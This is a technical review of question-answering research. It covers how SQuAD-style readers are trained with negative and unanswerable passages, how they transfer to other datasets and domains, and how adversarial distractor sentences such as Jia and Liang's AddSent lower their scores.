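The opposite error occurs when a paragraph answers the question in different words from the reference answer. Each SQuAD training question has only one reference answer, so if it is "within a cloud", a paragraph that says "inside clouds" becomes a negative example, and training lowers the score of a correct answer. Questions that depend on their original paragraph for context cause a similar problem. For "What was the first step in the reforms?", the search may return a paragraph about other reforms that gives a reasonable answer but still becomes a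 negative example.

Neither paper reports how many labels were wrong, but the results with positives alone suggest that accidental matches can do real harm. TriviaQA had about three retrieved positives per question, compared with 1.4 for SQuAD, and it lost 2.8 points when the reader trained only on retrieved positives. For the 2020 paper, the group kept only the highest-ranked positive for each question, which should remove many accidental matches. This left 64,244 positives for SQuAD, so about a quarter of the training questions had none.

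### Which negative passages to use

Xie and colleagues compared three ways of picking negatives from the retrieved paragraphs, without using the original datasets.

| Negatives chosen from the retrieved paragraphs | SQuAD EM | CMRC EM |
|---|---|---|
| Highest BM25 scores ("hard") | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| Lowest BM25 scores ("easy") | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| At random | 49.6 | 48.6 |

Training on hard negatives scored 2.4 points higher on SQuAD than training on easy ones. Easy negatives have low BM25 scores, meaning they share few words with the question, so the reader can easily reject them. Choosing negatives at random scored 0.4 points higher than using hard ones. The researchers took this as a sign that variety matters, but such a small difference is weak evidence. On CMRC, the choice made almost no difference. The researchers looked at the Chinese paragraphs and found few that were on the question's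 topic but lacked the answer, because their simple Chinese search had made nearly all the negatives easy.

They also varied the number of negatives. The scores were noisy, but more than two negatives per positive generally worked well.

Negatives can also be used to train a separate ranker instead of the reader. Semnani and Pandey tried three sources of negatives for Mindstone's ranker: other paragraphs from the same article that lacked the answer, paragraphs retrieved by BM25, and the five paragraphs that the ranker scored highest among 100 retrieved ones. Training on the first kind and then on the third worked best. The third kind contains the ranker's own mistakes, which are the paragraphs it still needs to learn to reject.

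Mindstone scored 53.9 with a BERT-Base reader. Its score fell to 47.8 when the ranker trained without the retrieved examples, and to 44.3 when the ranker didn't train on SQuAD's questions at all. Mindstone's reader never trains on negative passages, so a system can gain from them as long as another component learns to filter them out.

### How SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were written

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 negative examples, which are questions that SQuAD's paragraphs do not answer. Each question had to mention things from its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Workers could see the existing questions for each paragraph, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

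One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible but wrong answer. In a sample of 100 questions meant to be unanswerable, workers had swapped one name, number or date for another in 21 and used an antonym in 20, such as asking what led to the "decline" of rainforests when the text describes their spread. Seven could be answered from the text.

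These questions were much harder for the readers of 2018 than automatic negatives. The best reader reached an F1 of 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development set. When the researchers replaced the written negatives with other paragraphs from the same article, chosen by word overlap, a reader of the same design scored 83.0. About half of the readers' wrong answers on unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the workers had planted.

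Workers are expensive, so Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained a network to write unanswerable questions. They matched 20,240 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 that pointed to the same span, such as "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and the same question with "the waste management" in place of "the public schools". From these pairs, the network learned to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. Adding its questions to the training data raised BERT-Base's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 77.4 to 79.3. The network's training examples also came from SQuAD 2.0, so the improvement may not carry over to other datasets.

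SQuAD 2.0 and Yang's retrieved data both train a reader to reject phrases that look like answers but aren't. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to existing paragraphs, so the paragraph is always related to the question, and it almost always contains a plausible wrong answer. Yang's data pairs existing questions with paragraphs returned by a search engine, which range from nearly relevant to completely unrelated.

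### Does a SQuAD 2.0 reader know when to abstain elsewhere?

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with very simple questions. They took sentences from a collection annotated with events and asked where or when each event happened. The sentence "John was born in New York" doesn't answer "When was John born?" and contains no date that the reader could mistake for an answer. It doesn't answer "Where did John marry?" either, but the reader could wrongly answer "New York". They called the second type of question competitive.

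BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, reached an F1 of 81.0 on that dataset. On the new questions, it abstained for only 52 of the 250 competitive ones (21%) and 70 of the 246 others (28%). It usually still marked an answer when the sentence contained no date for a "when" question or no place for a "where" question.

One possible reason is that SQuAD 2.0's workers made sure the text always contained a plausible wrong answer, so the reader had little practice with text that didn't. This can't be the full explanation, because the reader did even worse on the competitive questions, which do have a plausible wrong answer. The test also uses single sentences instead of paragraphs, and some of its questions are awkward, such as "Where is the loss?" The reader's F1 on the answerable questions was only 62.4, so the unfamiliar format caused trouble there too.

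Sulem's group improved the results by first training BERT on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After training on MNLI and then SQuAD 2.0, the reader abstained on 76% of the easier questions and 46% of the competitive ones. When they reduced MNLI's labels to "contradiction" and "no contradiction", it abstained on only 47% and 26%. Much of the benefit seems to come from distinguishing statements the text supports from those it merely doesn't contradict.

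A later experiment gives a far more favourable picture of SQuAD 2.0. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) fine-tuned T5-XL, a generative reader, on Natural Questions. They paired some of the training questions with random excerpts from the whole collection and trained the reader to output "unanswerable" for those. They then measured how often it abstained on three kinds of text that don't answer the question.

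| Training data | Random text | Text about the question | Text mentioning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random negatives | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| With SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions added | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The reader trained with random negatives had probably learned only to recognise text on another subject, an extreme form of the problem with easy negatives. Adding SQuAD 2.0 almost completely solved this problem. Xie and colleagues also used random negatives, but took them from the search results for the same question, so they were usually much closer to the question.

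The result probably differs from Sulem's largely because of the test texts. Abdumalikov and colleagues had ChatGPT write one or two sentences about each question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the text mentions "an actor whose work was highly appreciated by the fans" but doesn't name one. A retrieved article would usually name several actors, one of whom would be a plausible wrong answer. The paper also doesn't report how often the improved reader abstained when the text did contain the answer, so some of its near-perfect score could come from abstaining too often.

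Neither experiment used passages from a search engine. The closest evidence comes from Cheng's group, who found that training BERT on SQuAD 2.0 first improved its results on TriviaQA, but they gave the reader documents known to contain the answer. Training on SQuAD 2.0 clearly teaches a reader to reject some passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. It is still unclear how far this can replace training on the system's own search results.

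### Generative readers that should ignore a bad passage

When a passage has no answer, an extractive reader can only abstain, but a large language model may be able to answer from memory. Training a language model on such passages can therefore aim to teach it to disregard them rather than abstain.

For *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13B in this way on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions. Each example included one retrieved passage, with equal chances of it being Google's top result, a result from around tenth place, or the top result for a different question. The target output was the right answer whichever passage was included. They left out questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory, because training on those might teach the model to make things up.

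When given Google's top result, the trained model outperformed both untrained models that used retrieval and models trained without retrieval. When given a passage about something else, it did about as well as a model trained without retrieval, so it had learned to ignore such passages. Models trained only on top results were much worse at ignoring them.

Yoran and colleagues also tried filtering the model's input without changing the model. A smaller network checked whether the passage supported the model's answer, and if not, the system used the answer the model gave without retrieval. The filter prevented retrieval from doing harm, but it also rejected many useful passages, so the gains were smaller.

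RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) is a similar method for a fixed collection, such as a company's documents. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on questions, each with one or more useful documents and several distractors. In some examples they removed the useful documents but kept the correct answer as the target, so that the model would have to memorise it. The target also included a chain of reasoning, generated by GPT-4, that quotes the relevant text.

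| Training of Llama 2 7B (score with documents supplied) | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 4.4 | 71.6 | 42.6 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 25.6 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| RAFT | 35.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |

HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research, and the Hugging Face test requires working code based on documentation. The large gains over the first row can't all be due to distractors, because the model in that row was trained without any documents. The reasoning chains also contributed a lot. Without them, RAFT did worse on PubMedQA than the model trained on questions and answers alone. A version trained with useful documents but no distractors would be a better comparison.

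Both methods sometimes reward a correct answer that the supplied text doesn't support. This helps if the model's memory is reliable, but it is a poor way to train a system that should decline when its documents are insufficient, because it teaches the model to answer anyway.

### Later versions and their costs

*SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) retested Yoran's method on two newer models, using seven question sets and five retrieved passages per question. An output counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. Llama 3 8B averaged 55.1 without the training and 55.2 with it, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.8 to 53.7. The newer models may have already learned some of what the method teaches during their general training. Yoran's training examples each contain only one passage, so they may prepare a model poorly for reading five.

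A 2025 successor, PA-RAG, trains the model to prefer answers that are better by several criteria. It raised Llama 3's average to 58.2 but lowered Qwen's slightly, to 54.3. For Llama 3, Kim and Park also separated questions whose retrieved text contained the answer from those whose text did not.

| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions, answer retrieved | Natural Questions, not retrieved | HotpotQA, answer retrieved | HotpotQA, not retrieved |
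|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.0 | 4.4 | 72.8 | 15.2 |
| PA-RAG | 85.3 | 2.0 | 81.3 | 13.4 |
| SCoNE | 82.0 | 6.8 | 79.5 | 19.6 |

PA-RAG improves accuracy by 7 to 9 points when the search succeeds, but the model gives fewer correct answers than before when the search fails. It seems to have become better at using the retrieved text and worse at ignoring it. This drop matters little if the user wants only answers backed by documents.

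Kim and Park's own method, SCoNE, does not use fine-tuning. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA to find five of the network's 458,752 internal units whose effect on the answer was strong and varied with the supplied text. They then multiplied the weights of those units by seven. SCoNE gave the highest average for both models, although the gain for Qwen was only about one point.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) extends the idea beyond retrieved passages. Its training examples contain up to three irrelevant pieces of data and one to three competing instructions. A separate block specifies which instruction and data the model should use, and the correct output is the same in every variant of an example. A model that chooses instructions or data by position or forceful wording will therefore make errors in training and learn to correct them.

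The type of training can matter as much as the examples. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a training set with random documents, unrelated chat histories and distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer, while another also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information in its reasoning.

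The tests covered 11 sets of tasks in retrieval, reasoning, safety and tool use. With a written distractor in the input, the 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 41.6 before training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 27.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.3 with the simple reward and 44.4 with the additional one. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the scores in the same order were 46.5, 22.9, 50.3 and 51.9. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more from the best method, rising from 24.6 to 33.4 on average.

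Lee and colleagues blame the failure of supervised fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases abilities that a model already had. This was hardly a risk for Yang's reader, which had only one task to learn. Qwen3 already had many skills, including an established way of reasoning before it answers, and training it to copy a different kind of answer could easily disrupt them. The comparison doesn't show that the distractors caused the damage, because it doesn't include a model trained in the same way on the same questions without them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best reward also improves performance on clean input, but their main comparison of training methods covers only input with distractors.

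## Does training on SQuAD help with other questions and other kinds of text?

Training on SQuAD helps a reading model with other questions, but much less than training on questions of the same kind. DrQA, searching all of Wikipedia with a reading model trained only on SQuAD, answered between 11.8% and 24.5% of questions exactly right on three question sets that, unlike SQuAD, weren't written from given paragraphs. Adding training examples from those sets raised the scores to between 20.7% and 36.5%. SQuAD is more useful as a first stage of training, especially when examples of the target questions are scarce. Comparisons with large language models mix reading tests like SQuAD with other data, so they don't measure what SQuAD itself contributes.

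### DrQA on questions that don't start from a paragraph

Chen and colleagues thought SQuAD's questions were too unusual to be the only test of a system that answers questions from a large corpus, so they added CuratedTREC, WebQuestions and WikiMovies. The questions in CuratedTREC and WebQuestions come mostly from search engines. CuratedTREC includes questions such as which US state has the motto "Live free or Die". The questions in WikiMovies, such as "Who wrote the film Gigli?", were built from film databases.

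These sets have questions and answers but no paragraphs, so Chen's group made training examples by distant supervision. For each training question, they retrieved five articles and kept the paragraphs that contained the known answer. They dropped paragraphs that lacked a name mentioned in the question, then chose up to five where the words around the answer best matched the question. This gave 3,464 examples for CuratedTREC, 4,602 for WebQuestions and 36,301 for WikiMovies. The same method gave 71,231 additional examples for SQuAD.

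They compared a reader trained only on SQuAD, readers trained on SQuAD and then on the new examples for one dataset, and a reader trained on all the data together. All of them used the same retriever.

| Test questions | Retrieval recall | SQuAD only (EM) | SQuAD, then own set (EM) | All sets together (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.8 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 29.8 |
| CuratedTREC | 86.0 | 19.7 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
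| WebQuestions | 74.4 | 11.8 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| WikiMovies | 70.3 | 24.5 | 34.3 | 36.5 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that some skill transfers, because the reader trained only on SQuAD was "not far behind" the one trained on everything. This seems generous for WebQuestions, where the additional data raised the score by three quarters. The SQuAD reader also had some help on WebQuestions and WikiMovies, where the system could only return answers from a list of candidates (1.6 million names for WebQuestions).

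They attributed most of the improvement to new data from the same domain rather than to transfer between datasets. On WikiMovies, for example, its own examples account for 9.8 of the 12.0 points gained. The SQuAD results support this view, since more than 71,000 new SQuAD examples from retrieved articles added only 1.3 points on SQuAD, while fewer than 3,500 CuratedTREC examples added 6.0 points on CuratedTREC. If the benefit came mainly from practice on retrieved paragraphs, the SQuAD score should have risen more.

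Poor retrieval doesn't explain the low scores either. The retriever found an answer string for a larger share of CuratedTREC questions than SQuAD questions, yet DrQA answered a smaller share of them correctly. On WebQuestions, the reader trained on SQuAD correctly answered only about 16% of the questions whose retrieved articles contained the answer, compared with 35% on SQuAD.

The experiment doesn't include a reader trained on each set's new examples without SQuAD, so it can't show how much SQuAD contributed to the scores in the last two columns.

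### Readers that get the text with the question

DrQA's tests measure search and reading together. Most research on transfer between question sets gives the model the text to read, which makes it easier to see what the model has learned but leaves out the search that the open-corpus task requires.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, trained BERT-Base on 75,000 examples from one question set at a time and tested it on others. Some of the text came from a search engine. For example, each question in SearchQA, a set based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, came with an average of 50 web snippets. So the reader often had to choose among many pieces of text, but it didn't have to search a corpus. The last column gives the score of a reader trained and tested on the same set.

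| Test set | Text supplied | Trained on SQuAD (EM) | Trained on the test's own set (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 31.8 | 46.0 |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia articles | 33.4 | 50.1 |
| TriviaQA | Google snippets | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| HotpotQA | Retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs | 11.8 | 24.2 |
| SearchQA | Google snippets | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| WikiHop | Wikipedia paragraphs | 4.6 | 52.9 |

On NewsQA and both versions of TriviaQA, the SQuAD reader got 62% to 69% of the score of a reader trained on that dataset. It almost completely failed on SearchQA and WikiHop. Each WikiHop question is a name paired with a relation from a database rather than a sentence, and SQuAD has no questions like that.

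The SQuAD reader did much better on TriviaQA than on SearchQA with snippets from the same search engine, so the snippets alone can't explain its failure on SearchQA. *Jeopardy!* clues are usually statements instead of questions, which may explain much of the difference. A reader trained on TriviaQA with Google snippets scored 39.2 on SearchQA, so training on another kind of trivia helped a great deal.

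Talmor and Berant also tested Clark and Gardner's older reader, which doesn't use BERT. After training on SQuAD, it scored 23.4 on NewsQA, 20.9 on TriviaQA with Wikipedia articles and 9.5 on SearchQA. The BERT reader scored 8 to 13 points higher on the first two but slightly lower on SearchQA. Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT helps most with text similar to its pretraining data, which included Wikipedia. Another possible reason for the SearchQA result is that the older reader used shared normalisation, while their BERT reader trained on each chunk of text separately, which would put it at a disadvantage when a question comes with dozens of snippets.

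Variety in the training data helped more than anything particular to SQuAD. The researchers combined 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, including SQuAD, into another training set of 75,000. The reader trained on this mixture scored 3 to 11 points higher than the SQuAD reader on each of the five smaller datasets kept out of training.

A competition in the same year tested such mixtures on a larger scale. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, supplied training examples from six datasets, including SQuAD, and tested ten teams' models on 12 others. These included biomedical questions, school exams, film plots and transcribed lectures. Each question came with a passage of up to 800 tokens that contained the answer, so the competition didn't test finding passages or declining to answer.

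The organisers' own BERT-Large reader averaged an F1 of 76.3 on the six familiar sets and 61.8 on the 12 new ones. The best entry, from Baidu, averaged 84.1 and 72.5. The new sets may be harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. To estimate its effect better, Fisch and colleagues also trained their reader on between 674 and 2,948 examples from each of six new sets. This raised its average F1 on those sets by 4.6 points, but it still scored lower on five of the six than Baidu's reader, which had no such training.

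The top three entries all used XLNet, a newer pretrained model than BERT. Apple's team also improved its reader by including passages without an answer in training, even though every test passage had one. Most readers split long passages into chunks, many of which contained no answer. None of the contest's main results come from a reader trained on SQuAD alone, so they show the value of the training mixture without isolating SQuAD's contribution.

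### What carries over from one set to another

The results so far don't show what a reader learns from SQuAD that carries over to other questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, suggest that much of it is finding text that shares words with the question. They trained BERT-Base readers on five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and tested each reader on all five, supplying the text for each question.

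A reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 reached an F1 of 48.7 on Natural Questions, 46.7 on TriviaQA and 41.1 on NewsQA. On each dataset, it scored higher than any other reader that had not been trained on that dataset. Readers trained on the datasets themselves scored 73.5, 58.7 and 60.1 respectively. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) reports that readers with high SQuAD scores do poorly on other datasets until they are trained on examples from them.

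Sen and Saffari then counted how many of their five readers answered each question correctly. When a larger share of the question's words appeared in the text, this number was higher for answerable questions but lower for unanswerable ones, because high overlap led the readers to mark an answer where there was none. This would be a particular problem after a BM25 search, because even the wrong passages it returns share words with the question.

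Other changes to the test data suggest that SQuAD rewards shortcuts. Shuffling the sentences in each test paragraph lowered the SQuAD reader's F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5. With the questions removed, the reader still scored 49.5, mainly by abstaining on unanswerable questions. Abstaining correctly also earns credit on the other datasets, so some of the apparent transfer may come from abstaining rather than finding answers.

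Some of what the reader learned was specific to SQuAD 2.0. When SQuAD 2.0 questions were negated, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", it stopped giving the original answer in almost every case, whereas readers trained on other datasets mostly ignored the negation. It could do this without understanding negation, because 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, so abstaining whenever "n't" appears would usually be correct. That rule would work badly on other datasets.

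Larger models rely less on words shared between the question and the paragraph. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) built a test of 365 questions, all sharing many words with their paragraphs and about half of them unanswerable. They trained two sizes of ELECTRA on SQuAD 2.0 to judge whether the paragraph answers the question. After one pass through the training data, both sizes were right on about 90% of the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, the smaller model was right 53.7% of the time and the larger one 71.4%. Sen and Saffari tested only BERT-Base, so their results probably overstate the problem for larger models.

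### Changing the text and changing the questions

Most of these tests change the text and the questions together. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed the text but collected questions as SQuAD did, with nearly the same instructions, interface and pay. They chose passages of similar length from four sources: other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD readers on the new questions, with the passages supplied.

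The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD examples. The table shows how much lower F1 was than on the original SQuAD.

| New text | All readers, average drop | BERT-Large, drop | People, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

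The small drop on new Wikipedia articles shows that years of competition on the same SQuAD questions had not made the models' scores misleading. Scores fell only slightly more on news articles, but BERT-Large's F1 fell by more than 11 points on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. People lost about 3 points on those two sources, roughly what they lost on new Wikipedia articles, so harder questions don't explain most of the models' drop.

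Miller and colleagues checked whether the new test sets differed in answer types, sentence structure or reasoning, and found that these differences explained little of the drop in scores. BERT's pretraining on books and Wikipedia is another possible cause, since that text is less like informal posts than like newspaper articles. Models that scored higher on SQuAD generally did better on the new text too. Apple's entry in the MRQA contest, trained on six question sets, beat every model trained only on SQuAD on the Reddit and Amazon tests, but many others trained on the same six sets were hardly more robust than the SQuAD models.

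Changing the text also changes the questions somewhat, because workers ask different things about a kitchen appliance than about an empire. Talmor and Berant avoided this problem by using the same TriviaQA questions with three kinds of text. A reader trained on Wikipedia articles scored 48.4 when tested on Google snippets, 12.3 points below one trained on the snippets. A reader trained on Google snippets and tested on Wikipedia articles scored 6.8 points below one trained on the articles. Training on Google snippets and testing on Bing snippets caused no loss.

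Comparing SQuAD with Natural Questions roughly isolates the effect of changing the questions. Both use Wikipedia, and the passages that Sen and Saffari used from the two sets have similar average lengths (96 and 120 words). On Natural Questions, their reader trained on SQuAD scored 25 F1 points lower than their reader trained on Natural Questions. The two sets also differ in how annotators choose the answer's boundaries, and the TriviaQA figures are EM scores, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that unfamiliar questions can lower scores at least as much as unfamiliar text.

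This fits DrQA's results. DrQA searched the same copy of Wikipedia for all four question sets, so a change in the kind of text can't explain why its SQuAD reader did so badly on WebQuestions.

### SQuAD as a first stage for biomedical questions

Specialist questions usually differ from SQuAD's in wording and in the kind of text that answers them, and training sets are small because experts are expensive. For example, the 2017 training data for BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, had only 413 questions with a single answer and 486 that ask for a list, such as the drugs in a cancer treatment. The competition supplies relevant snippets from research abstracts, so these tests measure reading without search.

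For questions with a single answer, BioASQ lets a system submit up to five ranked guesses. A correct first guess earns 1, a correct second guess 1/2, a correct third guess 1/3, and so on. The average across questions is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), shown below on a scale of 0 to 100. Answers to list questions get an F1 score based on the items returned.

*Neural Domain Adaptation for Biomedical Question Answering* (Wiese, Weissenborn and Neves, 2017) used a reader that predates BERT. *Pre-trained Language Model for Biomedical Question Answering* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used BioBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on biomedical articles. The two papers used different test questions, so their scores can be compared only within each paper.

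| Reader and training | Single answers (MRR) | Lists (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiese: BioASQ only | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Wiese: SQuAD only | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| Wiese: SQuAD, then BioASQ | 24.6 | 23.6 |
| Yoon: BERT-Base, BioASQ only | 28.8 | 35.4 |
| Yoon: BioBERT, BioASQ only | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Yoon: BioBERT, SQuAD, then BioASQ | 48.4 | 43.2 |

In the 2017 experiment, a reader trained only on SQuAD did slightly better on single-answer questions than one trained only on BioASQ. It did badly on list questions, because each SQuAD question has a single answer and the reader had not been trained to return several. Training on SQuAD and then BioASQ worked better for both kinds of question than training on either alone.

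Wiese and colleagues also tried to keep the reader from losing in the second stage what it had learned in the first, by penalising predictions that differed from those of the SQuAD reader. This raised MRR from 24.6 to 26.2 on single-answer questions, which resemble those in SQuAD, but lowered F1 from 23.6 to 21.1 on list questions, which do not.

Fine-tuning on SQuAD still helped after better pretraining. Yoon and colleagues found that biomedical pretraining added 10.9 points of MRR and that fine-tuning on SQuAD added another 8.8. BioBERT's pretraining had already covered the vocabulary, so SQuAD most likely helped by giving the model practice in matching a question to a span of text.

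### When the first stage stops helping

How much training on SQuAD helps depends on how many examples from the target dataset are available. Talmor and Berant trained BERT on SQuAD first and then on at most 15,000 examples from each of ten other datasets. On nine of the ten, this scored higher than training on the target examples alone, usually by 1 to 4 points. On WikiHop, it scored 4.7 points lower.

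They also tried larger amounts of target data on five sets with two kinds of reader, using the most similar other set for the first stage. In five of the ten comparisons, the first stage still helped with all 75,000 target examples. In the rest, training on the target alone was better once the reader had 30,000 to 50,000 examples. On average, readers with a first stage needed 49% of the target examples to reach 95% of the full score, compared with 86% for readers without one.

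Natural Questions has about 307,000 training questions, and training on SQuAD beforehand adds little. In *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering*, Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues (2019) gave a BERT-Large reader the whole Wikipedia article for each question. Training it on SQuAD 2.0 before Natural Questions raised its F1 on short answers from 55.4 to 57.0. This is weak evidence that SQuAD helps, because they also found that slight changes in the learning rate could move scores by a couple of points.

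When Pan and colleagues added 100,000 examples from other reading tests to the Natural Questions data, F1 fell slightly, to 54.7. They had chosen the examples for their similarity to Natural Questions, and about 80% came from SQuAD 2.0.

### Reading tests in the training of large language models

Developers of large language models often train them on reading tests together with many other tasks. *RA-DIT* (2023) fine-tunes both the language model and the retriever. The language model trains on 20 datasets covering dialogue, open-corpus questions, reading comprehension, summarisation and step-by-step reasoning. For the retriever, the developers chose datasets whose questions make sense on their own, unlike SQuAD questions that depend on their paragraph.

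According to *FedRAG* (2025), which presents software for this kind of training, fine-tuning either the retriever or the language model helped in the RA-DIT experiments, and fine-tuning both in succession helped most. The language model was fine-tuned on 20 datasets together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading comprehension data, let alone SQuAD. Measuring SQuAD's contribution would require training the same model on the same mixture with and without SQuAD, then testing both versions on unfamiliar questions with retrieved text.

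Language models could still get better at answering from retrieved text. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested Falcon3, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 3,600 questions from each of three sets. They compared its answers from memory with those it gave after a BM25 search of Wikipedia. Retrieval improved average answer quality on all three sets but made answers worse on more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. Many of the changes were close to zero, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on reading tests would prevent the harmful ones.

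Recent attempts to train large models to ignore irrelevant passages have had mixed results, so there is little reason to assume that training on SQuAD would help these models with other questions and other kinds of text. Those experiments didn't vary the amount of SQuAD-style data, but Qwen3's drops in performance after supervised fine-tuning suggest that training on SQuAD, which helped BERT with biomedical questions, could make a modern model worse at other tasks.

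## What happens when a sentence resembling the question is added to the paragraph?

A single sentence that resembles the question without answering it can make a SQuAD-trained model give a wrong answer. When Jia and Liang added such sentences to SQuAD's paragraphs in 2017, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, although the paragraphs still contained the right answer and the added sentences seldom misled people. BERT and its successors do better, but most still lose between 15 and 35 points. Training on the added sentences helps only if they vary in position and content, because otherwise the model learns to recognise them by their position.

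### How AddSent makes a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang's program, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the question or the correct answer. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
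2. It invents an answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. In this case the software recognises only that the true answer is a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
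4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

A question can have up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the reader and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks an approved sentence at random and needs no access to the reader. If the program finds no word to change, or the workers approve no sentence, the paragraph stays unchanged. The reported drop in scores is therefore slightly smaller than the drop on questions that do get a sentence.

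Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the end of the paragraph because people expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They also checked 100 added sentences that had misled one of the models. Only one could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

### How far the scores fell

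The test used 1,000 of SQuAD's development questions. The table gives F1 scores for the average reader, three individual readers and people.

| | Original paragraph | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen readers | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet, highest on the original | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader, highest on AddSent | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Logistic regression, the simplest | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
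| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddSent understates human performance because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph. People make occasional mistakes whatever the text says, so at least one of five attempts is likely to go wrong. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost an average of 28.8.

Jia and Liang examined the questions that four of the readers answered exactly right before the sentence was added and wrong afterward. These readers were two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, recurrent networks of DrQA's generation. Of their new wrong answers, 96.6% came from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their new mistakes were unrelated to it.

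A second program, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a grammatical sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through them one at a time. For each position, it tests 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, calculated from the reader's probabilities. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. It lowered the four readers' average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent lowered it to 31.3.

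AddAny's strings work mainly against the reader they were tuned on. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7 on strings tuned on it, but between 46 and 61 on strings tuned on the other three readers. AddSent's sentences transfer much better to other readers. The same ensemble scored 34.2 on the sentences chosen for it and 37 to 39 on those chosen for the others, which suggests that AddSent exploits a weakness the readers share.

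### Matching words and answer types

The reader seems to fail because it finds the sentence that shares the most words with the question and marks a phrase of the right type in it, a shortcut that works well on SQuAD. The sentence about Central Park repeats "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" and contains a proper noun, so a reader that uses this shortcut is likely to choose it. To reject it, the reader has to give the difference between ABC and NBC more weight than the shared words, although the two names have similar word vectors.

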